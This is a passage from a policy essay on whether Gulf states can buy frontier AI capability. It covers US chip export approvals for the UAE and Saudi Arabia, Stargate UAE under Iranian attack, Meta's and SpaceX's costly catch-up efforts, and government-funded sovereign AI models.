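After a licence is granted, Nvidia still has to fill the order. G42's first shipment had arrived by May 2026, a year after the presidents' announcement and six months after the approval. EnterpriseAM, a business news service, reports that AMD's and Qualcomm's products need the same American approvals, and that no rival yet matches Nvidia's Blackwell chips for training.

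### What Washington got in return

In March 2025 Sheikh Tahnoon, who controls G42, travelled to Washington to press for easier access to Nvidia's chips. During the trip the UAE pledged to spend $1.4 trillion on American technology, energy and infrastructure, which helped its case, according to Hawkins and colleagues. TechInformed reported that BIS issued a first set of licences, worth several billion dollars, under the May agreement after the UAE had committed to a "reciprocal" amount of investment on American soil. In his statement on the November approvals, Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba also listed Emirati investments in American data centres, energy systems and chip factories (*Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization*, 2025).

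The pledge is about 37 times the projected cost of Stargate UAE, but it should not be added to the price of the chips, because Abu Dhabi gets assets for the money and its funds would have bought some of them anyway. By the ambassador's count, the UAE had already invested $1 trillion in the United States before the pledge. The UAE gave up some freedom to invest elsewhere, though a ten-year promise is difficult to enforce. Even so, a country without a trillion-dollar portfolio could not have made the offer, so wealth did help to obtain a licence here.

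Aryam Investment 1, an Abu Dhabi company, bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency venture, in a $500 million deal, according to EnterpriseAM. Democratic members of Congress have asked whether the purchase influenced the chip approvals. Before the November 2026 midterm elections, they promised to investigate if they won control. Trump has said he did not know about the investment and that his sons handle the business.

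The approvals have other possible explanations. The Biden administration had already licensed Microsoft's chips for the UAE and made the country a Major Defense Partner in September 2024. If the Democrats' suspicion is right, money bought state permission directly, which is the kind of exchange Walzer thought societies should block.

### The rule of July 2026

On 10 July 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved the UAE into Country Group A:5 under American export law, alongside close American allies. The official text, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), also removes the UAE from two groups that mark concern, D:3 for chemical and biological weapons and D:4 for missile technology. Approved buyers there can now import many military and industrial goods without applying for individual licences.

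The UAE's move from country group D:4 to A:5 did not free Emirati buyers in general from needing a licence for the most powerful chips. BIS enforces its worldwide licence requirement for these chips only against certain D groups and against companies whose headquarters or ultimate parents are in the most restricted countries. The move would therefore have lifted the requirement for Emirati buyers in general, but BIS kept it for the UAE specifically and exempted a list of buyers.

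| Buyer in the UAE | Advanced chips without a licence? | End date |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | None |
| G42 and its cloud company, Core42 | Yes | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | None |
| State-owned corporations, government contractors and grantees, and other companies | No, unless BIS adds them to the list | Not applicable |

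BIS also said it intended to look favourably on applications involving MGX. The rule sets no limit on how many chips the listed buyers may import, so while it is in force G42 has far wider permission than it got in November 2025.

G42 and Core42 will have to apply to keep their approved status if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027. This condition appears in the explanation that BIS published with the regulation, while the regulation itself contains only the expiry date. Neither defines a US company. June Park, a political economist at Singapore Management University's Centre for Digital Law, told EnterpriseAM that the condition could mean moving the headquarters to the United States, placing the two firms under an American parent or changing who owns their shares.

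Under each reading, Abu Dhabi would have to give up something other than money. An American headquarters or parent would bring the emirate's main AI company more directly under American courts and regulators, and a change of shareholders could take it partly out of Emirati ownership. Core42 already has sites in New York State and Minneapolis, but nothing in the rule suggests that owning American data centres would count.

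Park expects the two companies to keep their present status without restructuring, but they would have to request it. The Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide on a request, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The decision therefore depends on three American political appointees, who can consider anything from a customer's compliance record to the state of the alliance. A new president could also reverse it, and G42 cannot pay in advance for the next administration's consent.

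Most of the purchase falls after 6 April 2027, when G42's exemption lapses. Stargate UAE is due to have 200 megawatts in its first phase and the other 800 by early 2028, so G42 will still need many of its chips after that date. OpenAI and Oracle, which are partners in the project, face no such deadline. They could keep filling the buildings with chips even if G42, which is constructing them, could not import any.

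Abu Dhabi could soften this by having a ministry buy chips, since the exemption for government agencies has no end date either. But the ministry could not simply pass them to G42, because BIS requires both the recipient and every end user to be on the approved list. The ministry would need its own engineers to build and run a large cluster, and the emirate has put most of that expertise into companies.

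### Power, buildings and an operator

Technology companies went to the Gulf partly because land and energy were cheap and available there, and the UAE could offer nuclear, solar and gas power for one site. But Zanon (2026) notes in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* that the planned campus, at full capacity, could consume power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand. Money can pay for new power stations, but they take years to build, so a rich buyer who starts late may have the chips before it has the electricity to run them.

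So far the buildings have been the slower part. The promotional site UAE Preferred gave the third quarter of 2026 as the target for the first 200 megawatts. In May the ambassador said they would come online "very soon". An executive at a state AI company told reporters that work had "never stopped" during the war and that the first phase was almost finished, according to El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial?* On 23 November 2026 Epoch AI still listed the project as under construction. Its satellite analysis found two partly built buildings, no clear evidence that work on others had begun, and no computing capacity in operation.

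Satellite images can be weeks old and do not show the inside of a building, so the executive may be nearly right. But the third-quarter target seems to have slipped. A wealthy buyer with presidential backing on both sides still has no working cluster there more than 18 months after the ground-breaking, and the frontier has moved a long way in that time.

The May 2025 announcement reserved the campus's computing resources for American hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and for approved cloud service providers. Epoch AI thinks it likely that G42 will own the chips in Stargate UAE and that OpenAI will use them. UAE Preferred advertised the project as "secure, sovereign and scalable compute to US companies", without making clear whose sovereignty this meant.

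The arrangement makes commercial sense for the Emiratis. OpenAI brings customers and the skill to keep a very large cluster busy, and G42 earns income while its staff learn the business. American firms can also teach those skills locally. Microsoft has nearly 100 engineers in the UAE and set up an engineering centre in Abu Dhabi in 2025. But while a tenant is using chips, the Emiratis cannot use them for their own training runs.

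### Building under fire

After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in early 2026, Iran began firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the strikes damaged two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. AWS is the largest cloud provider, and banks, shops and government offices run their software on it. Its services in the region were still disrupted six months later, according to a Reuters investigation carried by The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

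Some of the damage is permanent. AWS divides each region into zones so that customers can keep copies of their data in more than one place. According to EnterpriseAM, the company said in September that it could not restore access to data and resources that customers had kept only in one of its UAE zones.

Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had hit the Bahrain site because it helped supply the American military with intelligence. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed its location on a map. Two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has also come under attack. The American partnership that got Abu Dhabi its chips has therefore also given Iran a reason to attack them.

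Officials began to revise the plan soon after the first strikes. Four of Reuters' sources said the five gigawatts will probably be spread across a network of data centres around the country instead of a single campus. The government is considering underground halls, blast-resistant concrete, drone interceptors and electronic jamming. It may put the most sensitive systems, such as military ones, inside mountains in the northern emirates. The first phase is expected to go ahead with some extra protection. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned and that it was continuously reviewing the project's details.

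Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that none of this will stop the Gulf. *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman, 2026), written a month before the war, describes the chip approvals as part of a broader American policy of "Compute Diplomacy". Soliman told EnterpriseAM in the autumn that Ukraine had already expanded its computing infrastructure under attack, and had done it brilliantly. On this view, American cloud companies and the Gulf states now depend on each other too much for either side to leave.

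The construction figures support Soliman. The Middle East has roughly one gigawatt of data centre capacity, with another 2.2 under construction and 12 in planning, according to the property firm JLL. Physical protection also costs little compared with the chips. Fences, gatehouses and vehicle barriers cost $5 million to $20 million, and advanced security can account for up to 5% of construction costs, according to consultants cited by Forbes, as reported by EnterpriseAM. These measures keep out intruders, but stopping a missile takes air defence, which costs far more and which the state has to provide.

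The Ukrainian comparison is weaker on another point. Ukraine kept its own services running, largely by moving government data abroad, and its citizens had no alternative supplier. Most of the planned Gulf capacity is for American companies that serve foreign customers and could build their next data centre in Texas. Daniel Benaim, a former American diplomat who is also at the Middle East Institute, called the war an "economic earthquake" for states that had long sold themselves as safe havens. American tenants could hurt Abu Dhabi without leaving, by putting their best chips elsewhere.

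A state that runs its own systems is more exposed than a tenant of AWS, because AWS can move work to another country after a strike. Jesse Marks, who runs the consultancy Rihla Research & Advisory, asked in EnterpriseAM where a government would move a workload if its own isolated facility were hit. One answer is a "digital embassy", a small data centre on foreign soil that stays under the owner's laws. Estonia has kept copies of core government databases in Luxembourg on these terms since 2019, and Luxembourg's officials cannot enter without its permission. No Gulf state has one yet. Marks says the obstacle is persuading a host to accept sensitive machines that it may not inspect, which again takes another government's trust.

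### Saudi Arabia's smaller opening

Saudi Arabia started with the same chip approval as the UAE. In November 2025 its AI company, Humain, which is backed by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, received approval for up to 35,000 GB300s, as did the UAE's G42.

Humain's plans are many times larger than that. According to Particle.news' *U.S. Clears Nvidia AI Chip Exports to Saudi Humain and UAE’s G42*, the company said its projects would use about 600,000 Nvidia chips. Elon Musk's xAI would be the first customer of a data centre of roughly 500 megawatts, and AMD committed chips that could need up to a gigawatt by 2030. The November licence covers about 6% of the 600,000. At two kilowatts each, the licensed chips would draw about 70 megawatts, a seventh of the xAI site's capacity. Humain's list of partners shows that many suppliers want to sell to it, but gives little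 indication of how much computing power it can actually install.

The positions of the UAE and Saudi Arabia have differed since July 2026. The UAE's status is written into the export regulations, while Saudi Arabia has a licence that the US government can revoke for a particular product or user. Park told EnterpriseAM that such a licence "may be ephemeral".

Both states have enormous funds, so wealth does not account for the difference. Park points to defence and paperwork. The UAE is a Major Defense Partner of the United States, a status that only India shares, and BIS has an export control officer there who works with local authorities against smuggling. Park does not know whether Humain has a comparable arrangement. The UAE also signed its AI framework six months earlier, though Park gives that little weight.

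Links to China do not clearly distinguish Saudi Arabia from the United Arab Emirates. Huawei has run a cloud service in Saudi Arabia since 2023, but the Abu Dhabi funds Mubadala and the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority still invest in China, and members of Congress have raised concerns about both countries. A more persuasive explanation for the difference in their access to chips is that American officials know more about what happens to chips in Abu Dhabi. If that is right, a buyer can improve its access by letting a foreign government inspect its operations.

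### The building and what runs inside it

If Stargate UAE opens as planned, Abu Dhabi will host the data centre and G42 will probably own the chips. But OpenAI will decide which models run on them and will still own the weights. Larry Ellison, the chairman of Oracle, has said that the finished cluster could connect every Emirati government agency and business to the world's most advanced models. That would let them use the models but not control them, and AI use is already widespread in the country. Microsoft estimated in 2025 that 59.4% of the population used generative AI, the highest share in the world.

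As host, Abu Dhabi could cut the power in a dispute or refuse to let a tenant remove equipment. OpenAI also has to load its model weights onto computers there to answer requests from the site, which helps to explain why Washington attached security and reporting conditions to the chips. But a state that seized a tenant's weights would get one ageing model and lose its other tenants and its supply of American chips, so Abu Dhabi benefits most from the threat if it never carries it out.

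Only the chips that G42 can keep for itself could lead to control of a strong model or the ability to make one. Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and a run of that size needs something like 20,000 chips for a few months. G42's approval in November 2025 covered up to 35,000 chips of a newer and faster type, which gave Abu Dhabi permission to buy what is, on paper, enough hardware for a frontier-sized run. The first chips arrived only in May 2026, probably too late to help much with K2 Horizon, which came out that September. If G42 leases them to OpenAI, they won't help with K2 Horizon's successor either.

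## Hiring the researchers: Meta and SpaceX as test cases

The chips that G42 may import do not come with a research team, and under the lag formula a buyer that matches the leader's compute still trails by the age of its methods. Hiring researchers is the obvious way to close that gap, but whether it works depends on how much of a laboratory's know-how moves with them. Scholars studied that question in bomb design and industrial research long before it arose in AI. Since 2025 Meta and SpaceX have spent enormous sums on hiring AI researchers, and as American companies they met fewer legal obstacles than any Gulf buyer would.

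### Why skill resists purchase

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, distinguished two kinds of knowledge that a bomb designer needs. Explicit knowledge can be recorded in a report, diagram or computer file, so anyone can copy it. Tacit knowledge is skill that people have but cannot fully write down, such as how to ride a bicycle.

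In 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who had worked on the American bomb at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed diagram and description of it. The Soviet team had Stalin's full backing but still needed four years to build a copy, slightly longer than the Americans took to build the original. Britain had more than twenty scientists who had been at Los Alamos. According to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, they wrote a manual from memory and took five years to reproduce the bomb. Part of the delay in both countries came from producing the plutonium, which is a separate problem from designing the weapon.

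Iraq is a closer parallel to a rich state trying to buy a capability. From the mid-1970s it bought vacuum furnaces for casting uranium, a press for shaping explosives and high-speed cameras, mostly from Western companies, and it obtained computer programs relevant to weapons design. It still had no bomb by 1991. An Israeli air raid had wrecked its reactor in 1981, but MacKenzie and Spinardi also blame a shortage of skilled staff, whom Iraq could not buy the way it bought equipment.

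*Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) explained why a company may fail to use knowledge that is freely available to it. Absorptive capacity is the ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and apply it, and it depends mostly on what the company already knows. Doing research therefore produces discoveries and also helps a company follow other people's. Cohen and Levinthal expected limited results from trying to buy this capacity by hiring staff, paying consultants or taking over another firm, because much of the necessary skill is specific to one firm and newcomers acquire it only by working there.

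They also described a trap they called lockout. A company that stops investing in a fast-moving field gradually loses the ability to judge new developments, so it does not notice when it should start investing again. A government that only waits for free models to download runs the same risk.

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who studies how new ways of fighting spread between states, argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that a state needs an organisation that can change how it recruits, trains and operates, as well as the money to buy or build a technology.

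*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2018) gives the most sceptical account of what money can do. It argues that Imperial Germany could build a battleship comparable to Britain's Dreadnought, but that modern weapons are so complex that imitation no longer saves much time or money. In Gady's (2019) interview with the pair for *The Diplomat*, Mauro Gilli said that China had worked on one type of jet engine since the 1980s and had spent more than $20 billion on engines in the previous decade, yet its most advanced ones still exploded in ground tests. Because thousands of people each hold a small part of the know-how, poaching one brilliant engineer achieves little. Political scientists had objected that a determined state will find a way, and Gilli replied that experience takes a long time to acquire however much a country wants it. He was less reliable on drones, saying in the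 same interview that the debate about drone warfare had almost completely faded away. Iran has since fired drones at several Gulf states.

We might expect frontier AI capability to be easier to buy than the ability to build jet engines. Someone who steals an engine's drawings still has to learn how to build it, but anyone who copies a model's weights has a working model, so tacit knowledge matters much more for producing models than for controlling them. Researchers can also try an idea on a small model and learn quickly whether it works, which should shorten the time they need to become skilled. They can also change employers far more easily than Manhattan Project scientists, who could not have taken jobs in Moscow. An OpenAI researcher can start at Meta within weeks.

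Access to another company's secrets seems to achieve much less than hiring its staff. Microsoft has money, chips and access to OpenAI's intellectual property, but in July 2026 Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues (2026) judged in *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* that it had failed to use that access effectively and had wasted an early lead in coding assistants. They write for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, and are blunt about most companies.

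### Meta's new team

Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 405B were the best open models available when Meta released them. Llama 4 followed in April 2025 but disappointed users, and Meta later admitted that some of the published test results came from specialised versions it had never released, according to Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, decided to replace the team. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% nonvoting stake in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. The deal brought Alexandr Wang, Scale's chief executive, to Meta as its first chief AI officer, and Kan and colleagues describe it as a way to obtain Wang and the best of Scale's safety and evaluation staff. Meta also spent more than $1 billion buying out the venture fund of two investors, Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. By the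 end of June it had reportedly hired at least 14 researchers, most of them from OpenAI.

Kahn reports pay packages of up to hundreds of millions of dollars, including shares, and Kan and colleagues say that some passed a billion. A training run like the one that produced Claude Sonnet 3.7 cost a few tens of millions, so one $300 million package would have paid for about ten. Meta evidently thought such researchers were scarcer than training runs. However, lists of its hires include only people who accepted, so a buyer cannot learn from them how many researchers would refuse any amount of money.

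The new team took ten months to produce its first release, Muse Spark, which came out on 8 April 2026. Meta said it had spent nine months rebuilding its training software and methods from the ground up. Cohen and Levinthal would have expected such a delay. The organisation was also slow to settle. In March 2026 Meta set up a second AI engineering unit outside Wang's control, which many observers took as Zuckerberg hedging his bets. Ars Technica's *Inside Meta's attempts to play catch-up with AI* (2026) reports criticism of Wang's limited experience and trouble with internal politics. Meta also hired three people who had worked on securing compute for OpenAI, but by July one of them had quit because of the culture in Meta's infrastructure organisation.

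Meta says that Muse Spark's methods reach the capability of Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute, but the whole industry was improving over the same period. If methods become six times as efficient each year, a tenfold gain represents about 15 months of progress, and Meta made it in the 12 months between the two releases. By this rough calculation, most of the gain only kept pace with the frontier, and Meta narrowed the gap by about three months, or somewhat more.

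Besides hiring researchers, Meta assigned about 3,000 of its own engineers in May 2026 to write tasks and test environments for reinforcement learning. It also began recording employees' screens, keystrokes and mouse movements to collect examples of real office work, but softened the programme after staff objected. Kan and colleagues compare the 3,000 engineers with Mercor, a company that supplies expert-written training data to laboratories and logged about 2.5 million expert hours in the second quarter. That is equivalent to about 4,800 people working 40 hours a week.

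Meta expects to spend as much as $145 billion on AI in 2026, according to Engadget's *Meta says it's caught up to the frontier*. It is building five data centre clusters of at least a gigawatt each, and it trained its next models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, at the first of them, in Ohio. Meta released the models in October 2026 and said it had gone from rebuilding its foundations to "pushing the frontier" in fourteen months, KSL reported, or sixteen months counting from the Scale AI deal.

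### SpaceX and Cursor

Elon Musk started xAI in 2023 and secured its computing hardware first. Its Colossus data centre in Memphis reportedly has room for more than 200,000 GPUs, the processors that do most AI work (Asianet Newsable, *SPCX Stock Records 3-Day Slide*). SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, merged with xAI in February 2026. The AI business, now called SpaceXAI, had found few business customers and gone through several rounds of job cuts (Advisor Perspectives, *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition*, 2026). By the end of March all 11 of xAI's co-founders had left, according to ChatAI's *SpaceX Lands $60 Billion Cursor Deal as AI Expansion Accelerates*, and Musk conceded that the company "was not built right first time around".

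The company did not lack chips. In July, Kan and colleagues estimated that it was selling $26 billion of GPU capacity a year to Anthropic and Google. Since it is renting chips to rivals it is trying to catch, it either has chips to spare or needs the money more.

Cursor's coding assistant, launched in 2023, was popular with programmers, and coding is one of the most lucrative uses of AI. In April SpaceX obtained the right either to buy the company for $60 billion or to pay $10 billion "to work together", according to AM 920 The Answer's *SpaceX buys AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion*. The two companies began training a model jointly. SpaceX listed its shares on 12 June and announced four days later that it would buy Cursor.

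SpaceX paid entirely in its own shares. Fortune (2026) reasoned that this cost Musk almost nothing in theory, because the shares had risen so steeply. The $60 billion price came to about 444 million shares at the offering price of $135, but 300 million at $200. SpaceX was worth $2.64 trillion by then (Fortune, 2026), so the price was about 2.3% of the company's value.

The first model after the listing, Grok 4.5, was cheaper than its main rivals, and Musk admitted that Anthropic's Fable was "definitely better". Grok 4.6 followed on 12 August, two days before the Cursor deal closed. Cursor presented it as an early look at what the two companies could build together, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal*. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* reported that Grok 4.6 scored about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and just below Anthropic's Fable 5. Musk promised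 that Grok 4.7 would arrive in three to four weeks and "exceed all current models".

Less than five months after its founders left, xAI had a model close to the best on sale, which would be surprising if they had taken the company's know-how with them. Either the remaining staff knew enough, or Cursor's people filled the gap, or much of the know-how was widely known by 2026. Google also lost many of its leading AI researchers, including the chief scientist, Axios reported in August, yet in October Google's new Gemini 4 Argon tied with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in one comparison. Cohen and Levinthal wrote that a firm's absorptive capacity depends on the links between many people's abilities rather than on any one person's. If so, a laboratory can survive losing its top researchers, and a buyer who hires only those researchers gets less than it paid for.

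### How close they came

Comparing any of these models with the leaders means using several versions of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis replaces parts of the index as models improve, so a score on one version is a poor guide to a score on another. Muse Spark scored 52 at launch, but Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* now gives it an estimated 31. The current version, 5.0.1, gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

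| Date | Buyer's model | Index version | Score | Leaders on the same test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Before 4.1 | 52 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were ahead |
| August 2026 | Grok 4.6 | Probably 4.1 | Level with GPT-5.6 Sol | Fable 5 was slightly ahead |
| October 2026 | Muse Wonder Full | Not named | 56 | Claude Opus 5.5: 58; GPT-6 Astra: 53 |
| October 2026 | Muse Wonder | Not named | 52 | As above |
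| November 2026 | Muse Wonder | 5.0 | 44 | Claude Fable 5.2: 65 |

Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) is an independent source for April, though Meta gave the testers early access. Llama 4 Maverick had scored only 18 points on the same version of the test, according to eWeek's *Meta Debuts ‘Muse Spark’ AI, Challenging Rival Models From OpenAI, Google*. In June, when version 4.1 was in use, Artificial Analysis (2026) had Fable 5 at 60, Claude Opus 4.8 at 56 and GPT-5.5 at 55. Those are the nearest published scores for judging Grok 4.6.

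The October figures are less certain because Hindustan Times printed them without a version number, apparently from a comparison Meta had published. They cannot come from version 4.1, because the newer Fable 5.1 scores 53 on that version and its predecessor scored 60 in June. Artificial Analysis' own November score for the ordinary Muse Wonder is eight points lower than the one in Meta's comparison.

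Muse Wonder's score of 44 is also below Kimi K3.1 Pro's 47. By Raschka's count, Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best public model in early December, so Muse Wonder was presumably at least as far behind. Muse Wonder Full scored four points higher in October and would have come out closer. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, a few weeks after Meta's announcement, which made a gap that had looked like two points in October much wider.

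### What a month of lag cost

Dividing each company's spending by the months of lag it removed gives a rough price per month. The spending figures are uncertain, and the lag estimates are even less certain because nobody tested the mid-2025 models on today's index at the time.

If Meta was 12 months behind after Llama 4 and three months behind with Muse Wonder, it closed nine months of the gap. SpaceX closed four months if it was six months behind in the spring of 2026 and two months behind in August. Musk himself rated Grok 4.5 as comparable to Claude Opus 4.7, which was older than Anthropic's best model at the time.

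| What the sum counts | Spending | Months removed (assumed) | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta: Scale AI stake and the venture fund | $15.3 billion | 9 | $1.7 billion |
| Meta: the same plus all planned 2026 spending | $160.3 billion | 9 | $17.8 billion |
| SpaceX: the $10 billion price of working with Cursor | $10 billion | 4 | $2.5 billion |
| SpaceX: the purchase of Cursor | $60 billion | 4 | $15 billion |

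The lower figures understate the cost. Meta's figure excludes all chips and the pay packages, which could add billions. SpaceX's $10 billion is the price in a contract option that the company did not use, and it excludes Colossus. But that figure may be the better guide to the cost of outside help for Grok 4.6, since SpaceX released the model before it owned Cursor.

The upper figures are too high. Meta also uses its data centres to choose what people see on Instagram and to generate advertisements, and they will keep working for years. Meta had also not spent all of its 2026 budget by October. The buyers still own the Scale AI shares and Cursor's business, which has paying customers. But if Meta removed only six months of lag instead of nine, each of its figures would rise by half.

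Even so, the range gives a sense of scale. MGX's $20 billion paper gain on Anthropic's first day of trading would have paid for about a year of catching up at the low end of Meta's price range, and little more than a month at the high end.

Meta's supporters can say that money took the company from an embarrassing model to near the frontier in fourteen to sixteen months, far faster than the history of bombs and jet engines suggests. Kan and colleagues think it may pass Google, and in July they called it the only large cloud-scale company or new laboratory on course to have world-class data, talent and compute together. Sceptics can point to November, and to the models that the leading labs have not released. A portfolio manager told Axios in August that neither Meta nor SpaceX had caught up with OpenAI or Anthropic, and a Meta employee said the company still felt behind.

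The sceptics have the stronger case about where Meta stands now, and its supporters have the stronger case about how quickly it has caught up. Money cut the lag from about a year to a few months, and Meta and SpaceX have now spent about as much as anyone could to close the rest. Kan and colleagues project that by the end of 2026 Meta will have more AI compute than either OpenAI or Anthropic, and about as much training compute as each of them after excluding what it uses for advertising and recommendations. If that is right, a shortage of chips can no longer explain Meta's remaining lag. The remaining explanation is methods, which Meta is acquiring by hiring individual researchers from companies that keep developing new ones.

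### What a Gulf fund could repeat

A sovereign wealth fund could match the money. It could also buy much of the data, because the market is open to anyone. Mercor, Surge and Handshake each take in more than $1 billion a year, and laboratories pay more than $5,000 for a good coding task. At $5,000 each, 100,000 tasks would cost $500 million, a small fraction of the cost of Stargate UAE.

A Gulf fund would find it harder to copy the payment in shares. SpaceX bought Cursor with 2.3% of its own stock, and Meta can offer researchers publicly traded stock. The fund would have to pay in cash or in shares of a state company with no public price. Meta's purchase of Scale AI involved no foreign buyer, but a foreign state that bought half of an American AI firm would face a national security review.

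Both American companies had a head start. Meta had trained several generations of models, had tens of thousands of employees whose work it could record, and needed no export licence for its chips. MacKenzie and Spinardi found a similar pattern in weapons. Because three of the four states that followed the United States from an atomic to a hydrogen bomb did so faster than the Americans had, they suggested that tacit knowledge counts for more in the first step than in later ones. A fund starting from nothing would be taking the first step.

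Researchers' movements support the same conclusion. Every researcher whom Kan and colleagues name among Meta's hires came from another American company, mostly OpenAI or Thinking Machines, a young laboratory whose founding team Meta hired from several times. Most of them probably kept their homes and friends when they changed employers. Moving to Abu Dhabi would be much harder, especially now that Iranian strikes have hit the UAE.

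Abu Dhabi has so far recruited researchers through a university. MBZUAI opened as a graduate school for AI and hired its president, Eric Xing, from Carnegie Mellon. An academic post can attract people whom Meta's money would not, especially since the university's Institute of Foundation Models publishes the training data and code that commercial laboratories keep private. The institute also has teams in Silicon Valley and Paris, so researchers can work on K2 without moving to the Gulf.

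Employing researchers in California solves the recruiting problem, but as in the chip negotiations, it means accepting American legal control. American rivals can also easily hire the researchers away. MBZUAI trains its own students as well, but a graduate who learns to build large models in Abu Dhabi will be as valuable to Meta as to the emirate.

The institute has at least kept Abu Dhabi from being locked out. Its team has trained one model after another, so it can judge whom to hire and which new methods to use its chips on. K2 Horizon scored 31, the same as the current estimate for Muse Spark, which Meta had released five months earlier after spending billions on people. The tie is approximate, since the versions may also differ, but it suggests that a modest group with good researchers can get about as far as Meta did on its first attempt.

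Meta then trained Muse Wonder at a gigawatt-scale site and released it six months after Muse Spark. Abu Dhabi's gigawatt of computing capacity is due in 2028, and OpenAI will probably be the one using it.

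## Models that governments have paid for

Abu Dhabi is one of many governments paying for an AI model of their own. By June 2026, governments outside the United States and China had backed about 63 model projects, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI* from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that keeps an index of such projects. "Sovereign AI" has no settled definition, but it roughly means AI that a country can run and change without another country's permission.

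### What the index counts

The published method of CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) sets three conditions for including a project. First, the government must have committed to the project in a document, such as a contract or a strategy that names it, and must contribute money, chips or something else of value. Second, the government must describe domestic AI as a national interest. Third, the project must produce computing infrastructure, a model or a dataset. Where the budget is public, the state's share must be at least $2 million for infrastructure or $250,000 for a model or dataset. The index excludes the United States and China, as well as contracts that only buy access to a commercial model.

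With floors that low, the number of projects is a poor guide to their size. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts 184 projects in 67 countries, up from one project in January 2023. About 59% are infrastructure and 32% are models. But the ten largest spenders account for roughly 90% of disclosed investment, and the UAE and Japan alone for nearly two-thirds.

CNAS warns that these totals combine announced roadmaps, signed contracts and money already spent. One Abu Dhabi entry looks far too high, listing a government cloud with more than 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and a budget of $3.54 billion, or nearly $900,000 a chip. At Epoch AI's price for Stargate UAE, and assuming two kilowatts a chip, that project costs about $76,000 a chip, including buildings. The $3.54 billion matches the cost of the emirate's whole plan for an AI-native government, so the index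 has probably listed that plan's budget for a single cluster.

More than three-fifths of the infrastructure and model projects have a disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. So about half of all these "sovereign" projects have a known American partner. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects.

Most governments that want a model fine-tune an existing open-weight one, continuing its training on a smaller set of their own data. Of the 25 projects that name their starting point, 14 used Meta's Llama. Another 21 projects trained a model from scratch. That is a third of the 63 model projects, although CNAS puts the share at about 40%. About two-thirds of the from-scratch models have fewer than 70 billion weights, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3, and CNAS says all the from-scratch models lag far behind the frontier.

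### The Gulf's models

Abu Dhabi has paid for several families of models. The Technology Innovation Institute makes Falcon, G42 has backed the Arabic-language Jais models, and MBZUAI makes the K2 series. In September 2025, MBZUAI and G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Qwen 2.5 from the Chinese company Alibaba. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (Chavez, 2026) points out that the release came only months after Stargate UAE was announced. By then G42 had sold its shares in Chinese companies and dropped Huawei to satisfy Washington, but it could still download a Chinese model for free.

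The Emirati team saved the cost of pretraining by starting from Qwen, so the model is a poor guide to what Abu Dhabi could build alone. K2 Horizon, from a year later, is a better guide, and it scored less than half as much as Claude Fable 5.2 on the Artificial Analysis index.

A shortage of money does not explain that gap. Woodward and Rogoyski cite about $148 billion in AI investment by the UAE at home and abroad since early 2024, though that total covers far more than models. G42's first licensed chips probably came too late to help K2 Horizon much, and the emirate divided its effort between institutes with different aims. Falcon's makers value efficiency over size, and by that standard its lead in Emirati dialect is a success.

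Saudi Arabia aimed lower still with ALLaM, its national Arabic model, which its developers built on Llama. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that fine-tuning a national model costs single-digit millions of dollars. Humain's data-centre plans are worth more than $100 billion, over 10,000 times as much. ALLaM is meant to serve Arabic speakers whom the market leaders neglect, and it was never going to compete with GPT or Claude.

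This approach is vulnerable because it depends on developers continuing to release open models. Alexandr Wang said that Muse Spark "in its current form is not suitable for open sourcing", according to Chavez, who adds that Alibaba has hinted at keeping more of its own models closed. A fine-tuned model falls behind if nobody can rebuild it on a newer base.

Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, try to put a state's control over its models into a formula. Both work at the consultancy Accenture, and they apply their model to Saudi Arabia and the UAE. Control over models, M, runs from 0 to 1:

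M = min{1, 1 − e^(−a x) + θ D C}

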